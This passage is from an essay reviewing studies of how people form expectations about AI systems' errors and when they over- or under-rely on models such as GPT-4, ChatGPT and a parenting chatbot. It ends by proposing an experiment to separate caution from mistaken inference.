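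The size of the update matters too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Major overhauls disrupted earlier judgments more than minor updates did, and the losses shrank as one line of models matured. This suggests that users should recheck what they know about a model after a major release and can worry less about small revisions.

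These three studies tested models without users, so they don't measure how much people lose when a language model changes. People may be slow to react to a change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

### Generalizing from a few answers

The objects in the factory game differed in only a few ways, so participants soon saw every kind, but nobody can try every kind of question on a language model. Users have to infer from a few answers how it will do on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the pattern of these inferences the human generalization function. For any two questions, the function describes how likely a person thinks the model is to answer the second correctly after she has seen its answer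 to the first.

To measure this, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate for the first. They collected 18,972 judgments across 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs where a change was likely.

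A small language model trained on these judgments could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's minds. Its predictions suggest that people learn more from failures, since the average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People also drew some reasonable but false conclusions. Those who saw a Llama 2 model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, but the model got the arithmetic wrong.

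Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show that a better model can give its user worse results. One model can only do arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. A user correctly concludes that the first is only good for arithmetic, uses it only for that, and gets only right answers. She then sees the second solve a hard calculus problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gets wrong answers to her single-variable questions.

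Whether the second model leaves her worse off depends on the payoffs. Suppose she has one question of each kind. The first model gives her one right answer, and the second gives her two right answers and one wrong one. With the payoffs from the factory game, she gains 4 cents with the first model and loses 8 cents with the second. But if a wrong answer cost her less than a right one earned, she would do better with the second model despite her mistaken belief.

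The researchers then scored eight real models, from Alpaca, a small model, to GPT-4, on how well people's expectations matched each model's results. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca lowest (0.466). When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for a user who needs to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored lower (0.379) than Alpaca (0.392). The researchers conclude that more capable models can do worse when errors have serious consequences, because people become overconfident about them.

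This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the gap is small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and the expectations came from the program that predicts people's judgments, not from people who had used these models. The score also leaves out much of what matters to a user. The researchers divided it by a weighted count of each model's right and wrong answers, so that every model could score up to 1. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score mostly reflects how confident people were on the questions a model got wrong. That confidence works out to about 61% for Alpaca and one or two percentage points more for GPT-4.

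But GPT-4 gets far fewer questions wrong. Suppose a weak model misses 60 questions in a hundred and a strong one misses 20, and people accept 61% of the weak model's wrong answers and 63% of the strong one's. They would accept about 37 wrong answers from the weak model and 13 from the strong one. The result suggests that people are no better at spotting a stronger model's errors, but it doesn't show that they would be safer with a weaker model. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones.

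*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked how people's expectations changed over a longer series of answers. In the experiment, 240 people used a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. Its accuracy differed between tasks but stayed fixed within each one. Participants changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. For example, a user might start with an estimate of 80%, held as firmly as if she had already seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. If the system then gets four of the next ten right, she has twelve right answers out of twenty and should lower her estimate to 60%. If she adjusted only half as much, she would lower it to 70%.

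Expectations also carried over from one task to the next. Participants who rated the system ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues say that rational users would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because good performance on one task is often some evidence of a good system. Carrying expectations over is a problem mainly with machines whose abilities are uneven, where success at grammar is little evidence of success at planning travel. Users of such machines would do better to keep a separate record for each kind of task, which would give them the map of weak spots that a blind user in Gans's model lacks.

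### Teaching people about errors

Users would not have to discover a machine's errors themselves if someone told them where to look. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short descriptions of known failures, such as a note that the system is only 20% accurate on this type of case. They see such descriptions as a stopgap for faults that developers know about but can't easily fix, since repairing one may cause others.

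The 225 participants detected fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Each judged 30 cases. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's answers, and some saw both the answers and the descriptions. The system's scripted answers were right in 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but in only two of five cases in one problem group and one of five in the other. The descriptions appeared only on the ten problem cases.

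The earlier figures for fake hotel reviews and birds come from this study. In those figures, the people who had the AI's help also saw the descriptions, and they did better on both tasks than people who worked alone. They did no better on satellite images, probably because people working alone already got about 90% right. But they had no clear advantage on any of the three tasks over people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. With only about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

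The descriptions worked best where people already had the skill to correct the machine. Without help, participants could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart fairly well. They did worse when they saw the AI's mistaken answers, and the descriptions brought them back to their original level. With hotel reviews, the descriptions did not clearly improve accuracy on the problem cases. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. Yet each review was either real or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answers in both problem groups would have got seven of those ten reviews right. Adding the 19 ordinary reviews that the AI got right makes 26 out of 30, or 87%, compared with 73% for the AI alone. A description might therefore help more if it included an instruction, such as "choose the opposite answer".

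Asking users to look for the faults has been less successful. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), Gaole He, Abri Bharos and Ujwal Gadiraju had people debug an AI system, hoping this would teach them when to rely on it. In their study of 234 people, the exercise did not make reliance more appropriate. Participants relied on the system less afterwards, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early. People in the 2015 experiments reacted to a forecasting model's errors in much the same way. Seeing a machine's errors can lower people's opinion of it without teaching them where it goes wrong.

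Training people before they use a machine has had mixed results. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues developed a method that finds groups of cases where people and a machine differ in accuracy, describes each group in words, and teaches users the descriptions. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training made people more accurate when they classified images with a machine's help, but not when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

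Stringham and colleagues thought the second result might be due to how Mozannar's group measured success. A person may correctly doubt the model's answer to a chemistry question but not know the right answer herself, so her score doesn't improve. Stringham's group repeated the training with 20 people and asked them only whether they would use the AI for each question. Eighteen got better at predicting when the model would fail. Participants without graduate-level training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others. However, everyone saw the same questions before and after the training, and there was no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

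The training also made people worse at predicting the model's failures on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. The researchers think participants applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. People may remember a description and still struggle to recognise the cases it covers.

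It is also unclear how many of a good model's errors people could be taught to expect. Stringham and colleagues judged a possible lesson by two measures. Its coverage is the share of the model's errors that it describes, and its error ratio is the number of wrong answers for every right one in the group it describes. If a model makes 50 errors and gets 15 of 30 questions about linear equations wrong, a lesson about linear equations has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 1. The researchers counted a lesson as worth teaching if the ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model was wrong at least a third of the time. The right threshold depends on the stakes. With the factory game's payoffs, users should stop accepting answers once more than a fifth are wrong, which is a ratio of 0.25.

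On a set of school mathematics problems, five lessons met the researchers' threshold for GPT-3.5 and covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one lesson met it for GPT-4o, a stronger model, and covered 11.2% of its errors. A lower threshold would add lessons, but each would also steer users away from more right answers. Even a user who applied the GPT-4o lesson perfectly would have no guidance on almost nine in ten of the model's errors, and might need a new lesson after the next update.

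## Do people discount machines because their errors are unpredictable?

A user with no guidance on most of a model's errors may have good reason to rely on it less, but that reason justifies her choice only if she acts on it. Suppose the business owner avoids the scattershot adviser because she dislikes its name. She may be better off because its errors are scattered, but she would have avoided the cautious adviser too if it had had the same name. Defending people who discount machines therefore requires showing both that machine errors are hard to predict and that people discount less when the errors are easy to predict.

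Few experiments have directly tested whether people discount machines because their errors are unpredictable. Most have instead varied how strange the errors look to people, but a strange error can be easy to predict.

### Expecting machines to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, study what they call human projection, the assumption that tasks people find hard, or similar to each other, are also hard or similar for a machine. They start with how people judge each other. Suppose a strong student gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 20%. The weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy question (20% against 2%) but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80% against 40%). If a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, one failure on an easy question lowers the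 chance that he is strong from 50% to 9%, while one failure on a hard question lowers it only to 33%.

This is sound reasoning about people, but it can mislead when a machine finds different things hard. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for a machine as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine,

where λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

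ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) and adults online answered 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems regardless of how hard they were for humans, even among those that almost every adult solved. Current models would do much better, but the experiment is about what people expect from a machine whose errors don't depend on how hard a problem is for humans.

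Next, 911 people each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved them. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. The estimates for ChatGPT averaged 80%, very close to its real score. But they fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, although its accuracy hardly changed. Estimates for the randomly chosen person fell about as steeply among the participants who thought most highly of that person, so people seem to have thought of ChatGPT as someone very good at mathematics. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, but did not discount it overall.

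Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one more problem, and revised their estimate for a hard one. A failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by about five percentage points more than a failure on a hard problem. Difficulty mattered more after a success, with a solved hard problem raising estimates by about 13 points more than a solved easy one. Projection may therefore lead to too much trust at least as often as too little.

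### Too much reliance and too little

In a second experiment, people had to choose whether humans or a machine should answer ten grade-school problems and ten high-school problems. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the machine solved 66% of each. Using the machine only for the high-school problems would give an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using the machine throughout and 10.1 for using humans throughout.

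Before deciding, participants made 60 practice choices between a random human and the machine, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. One group saw the machine presented as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group saw the same machine presented as a plain "black box". In the black-box group, 73% made the best choice and 15% used the machine for everything. In the Morgan group, those figures were 55% and 34%. The rest, about one person in nine in each group, used the machine too little, so the humanlike presentation increased overuse without noticeably changing underuse.

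Projection can produce both mistakes. A person who projects completely believes that whoever is better at one kind of problem must be better at the other. If she sees the machine get 66% of the high-school problems right, where humans get 23%, she gives it the grade-school problems too, even though humans do better on those. If she sees only its 66% on the grade-school problems, where humans get 78%, she keeps it away from the high-school problems, where it would help most. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person never settles on using the machine for just one kind of problem, even when that is best.

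The evidence that a plain presentation improves choices is weak. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and in an earlier sample of 309, the black box reduced overuse but did not lead people to make the best choice more often. The researchers think the earlier participants misjudged which problems humans find hard, so the researchers labelled the problems by school level the second time. They also picked the success rates to make overuse likely. The experiment therefore shows that projection can distort reliance, but it is not evidence that people discount machines.

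### Equally useless answers

Better evidence of discounting comes from a study of parents. Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, matches each question to an answer that staff have checked, so when it fails, it gives a good answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents five real exchanges each, three helpful and two useless. In the useless exchanges, one group saw misunderstandings that a reasonable person might have made, and the other saw stranger ones. For example, when asked which brand of car seat to buy, the chatbot might explain where to install the seat (a reasonable misunderstanding) or discuss brands of baby food (a strange one). Other parents had rated the two answers in each such pair as equally useless.

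Participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange errors than after the reasonable ones. All participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a library of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Only 3.3% of the reasonable-error group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the strange-error group (about 6 people) used the chatbot over the next three weeks.

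This is good evidence that strange errors reduce reliance, because the two groups saw the same number of errors and the answers were equally useless. It is much less clear that the parents were worried about unpredictability. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will notice immediately, whereas a near miss might mislead her. If participants had cared mainly about errors they might not catch, the strange ones should have bothered them less. They probably took the strange errors as a sign that the chatbot was bad.

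Both groups saw errors by the same chatbot, which usually gives useful answers, so the gap between their opinions can't reflect a difference in its quality. But thinking less of it after a strange error may still have been reasonable, because the participants had little way of knowing how good it was. Chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food may well be worse on average than those that don't, in which case a strange error is some evidence of low quality. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. They point out that a typical user knows very little about how an AI system works, so assuming that it will perform like a person "could be entirely rational". A user who learned about each task separately would avoid some false conclusions, but she might also learn more slowly. Lack of knowledge is a weaker excuse for people who have already made sixty practice choices.

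### Strange errors with a clear pattern

Anthis and colleagues also expected strange errors to reduce reliance. They had 577 American adults watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. If a participant's bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, she paid that price and used the tool. Otherwise she paid nothing and did not use it. She therefore had no reason to bid more or less than she thought the chance was worth.

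Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Errors on simple diagrams did lower participants' opinion of AI's usefulness slightly more than errors on complex ones. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

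To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment from clarity. An error pattern is aligned if it matches what the user expected, and clear if she is confident about what the tool can and can't do. If a tool fails only on the simplest diagrams, its error pattern is badly aligned but quite clear, especially since participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. The scattershot adviser's errors are neither aligned nor clear. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach because a user needs fewer examples to confirm what she already believed, but experience or an obvious pattern can also produce clarity.

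The researchers expect that a lack of clarity would reduce reliance more than a lack of alignment would. Reasonably cautious people would respond this way, but the experiment could not test the prediction because both patterns were about equally clear.

The bids were also an insensitive measure. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the number of errors. Two extra errors should then have lowered bids by ten cents, but they lowered them by only two or three. Success also depended on how well participants wrote their own instructions, which may explain part of this gap. Bids that barely responded to the number of errors would be expected to respond little to where the errors fell. The margin of error is wide enough to include a difference of about three cents, as large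 as the effect of two extra errors. Average bids could also hide learning. Someone who had worked out that the tool failed on simple diagrams would bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out.

### Noticing errors

An older result points more clearly to a mistaken inference. In the first of two experiments that Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson published in 2006, people searched for targets with an automated aid that missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and performed worse overall. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where it had missed nothing. Someone who had worked out that the aid missed targets only on easy trials would have relied on it more on the difficult ones.

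Errors on easy tasks may also count for more simply because people notice them. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people thirty sentences, each labelled as describing a laptop or a jacket. Three of the five sets of labels contained eight errors, and so were 73% accurate. Participants judged the set with errors on easy sentences, such as one that mentioned pockets and a hood, to be 66% accurate. They judged the set with errors on difficult sentences to be 73% accurate, and the set with errors on sentences that could have described either product to be 78% accurate.

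Participants had marked each label as right or wrong without learning the correct answers, and many said they agreed with the label when unsure. The table compares the share of labels they rejected with the share they later thought had been wrong. In every row, 27% of the labels were actually wrong.

| Where the errors fell | Labels rejected | Labels later thought wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 36% | 34% |
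| Difficult sentences | 21% | 27% |
| Sentences that fit either product | 14% | 22% |

Participants in the top row did not add a penalty for silly mistakes. Their estimate was slightly lower than the share of labels they had rejected, so noticing more errors is enough to explain their low opinion. Papenmeier and colleagues did not measure reliance or tell participants whether a person or a machine had produced the labels.

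Whether people notice an error may also explain part of the parents' reaction, since a near miss can look helpful to someone who reads quickly. It can't explain the estimates of ChatGPT's performance, because the researchers told those participants whether each answer was right.

### The wish to be exactly right

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, report nine studies with 4,820 participants and offer another explanation of discounting, unrelated to strange errors. They propose that people become less sensitive to error as it grows, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between being off by ten and off by twelve. People therefore favour the method that seems most likely to give a nearly perfect answer, even if it does worse on average.

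In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) expresses this as a penalty of e^α for an error of size e, with α between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5, so the penalty is the square root of the error. A formula that is always off by 4 has a penalty of 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but a smaller average penalty, about 1.6. Someone with these preferences would choose the person over the formula.

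Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes some of the 2020 experiments. Participants paid more for a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect, even when its average performance and their expected earnings were the same. As the researchers made a task more uncertain, participants became more likely to choose their own forecasts over the best possible algorithm, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

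The later studies suggest that this preference is not just confusion about numbers. In one, participants rated how happy they would be with predictions of how many of a flower's five petals would have spots. On a nine-point scale, ratings were 2.3 points lower for predictions off by one petal than for exactly right ones, and fell by less than one point for each further petal. In two others, people with better number skills were more likely to predict the most common outcome, or one tied for most common, which gives the best chance of being exactly right.

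These preferences are hard to reconcile with a fear of rare, large errors. People with that fear should choose the steady formula, but Dietvorst and Bharti found that people prefer the more variable method when all else is equal. *A Cloudy Future*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of their research, nearly reverses the researchers' explanation by saying that people distrust computers because their errors "seem more pronounced on the very rare occasions they occur".

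A wish to be nearly right also can't fully explain the 2015 experiments. People lost money by rejecting a model even when only near-perfect forecasts earned anything, so they must also have overestimated how often a human would make such a forecast. And the theory applies only to forecasts that can be more or less wrong. If the owner asks whether an expense is deductible, the answer is either right or wrong, so the wish to be right should lead her to the more accurate adviser.

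*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, a representative survey, found no sign that people become less sensitive to further errors as an algorithm's errors add up, and no link between people's willingness to take risks and the errors they would accept. This doesn't directly contradict Dietvorst and Bharti, because their theory is about the size of errors and the survey was about the number. But respondents accepted fewer errors of some kinds, such as overlooking suitable job applicants, from algorithms than from human experts. Holding machines to a stricter standard would lead people to discount them regardless of the pattern of their errors.

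### Separating caution from a mistaken inference

The harder a machine's errors are to locate or catch, the less a reasonably cautious person should rely on it. Participants in the factory game did something like this when they learned to override Marvin on one recognisable kind of object and accept its other answers. The small difference in bids for the diagram tool is also weakly consistent with caution. The people who distrusted the target-detection aid on difficult trials made a mistaken inference, as did those who gave Morgan every problem after seeing it do worse than humans on the easy ones. The parents' reaction is harder to classify, because a mistaken conclusion about Dewey may have come from a sensible rule about chatbots. Participants who hoped to beat an algorithm they knew was better on average understood the odds but were not being cautious.

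An experiment could separate caution from projection by using four machines that each get 90 of 100 tasks right. Participants would know that figure and could see how hard each task was for people. As in the factory game, they would gain 4 cents for each correct answer they accepted and lose 16 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the most a user could expect to earn if they knew the error pattern.

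| Tasks the machine gets wrong | Best earnings per task |
|---|---|
| The ten simplest | 3.6 cents |
| The ten hardest | 3.6 cents |
| Ten at random from the simpler half | 2.0 cents |
| Ten at random from the harder half | 2.0 cents |

After some practice, cautious participants should bid more for the first two machines than for the last two, and whether the errors fall on simple or hard tasks should not affect their bids. Participants who project should bid less for the machines that fail on simple tasks. They should also trust those machines less on the hardest tasks, where the machines are always right. If the researchers explained the pattern to half of the participants, any discount due to ignorance of it should disappear among them. The researchers could also tell some participants that a person had produced the same answers. Since the errors would be identical, lower bids for the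 machine would suggest that participants hold machines to a stricter standard.

Anthis and colleagues propose a similar follow-up, in which errors depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or occur at random. Testing whether people want to be exactly right would require numerical forecasts instead. Participants could choose between two machines with the same average error, one that is always slightly off and one that is usually exact but occasionally far off. Those who feared rare, large errors would choose the first, and those who wanted to be exactly right would choose the second.
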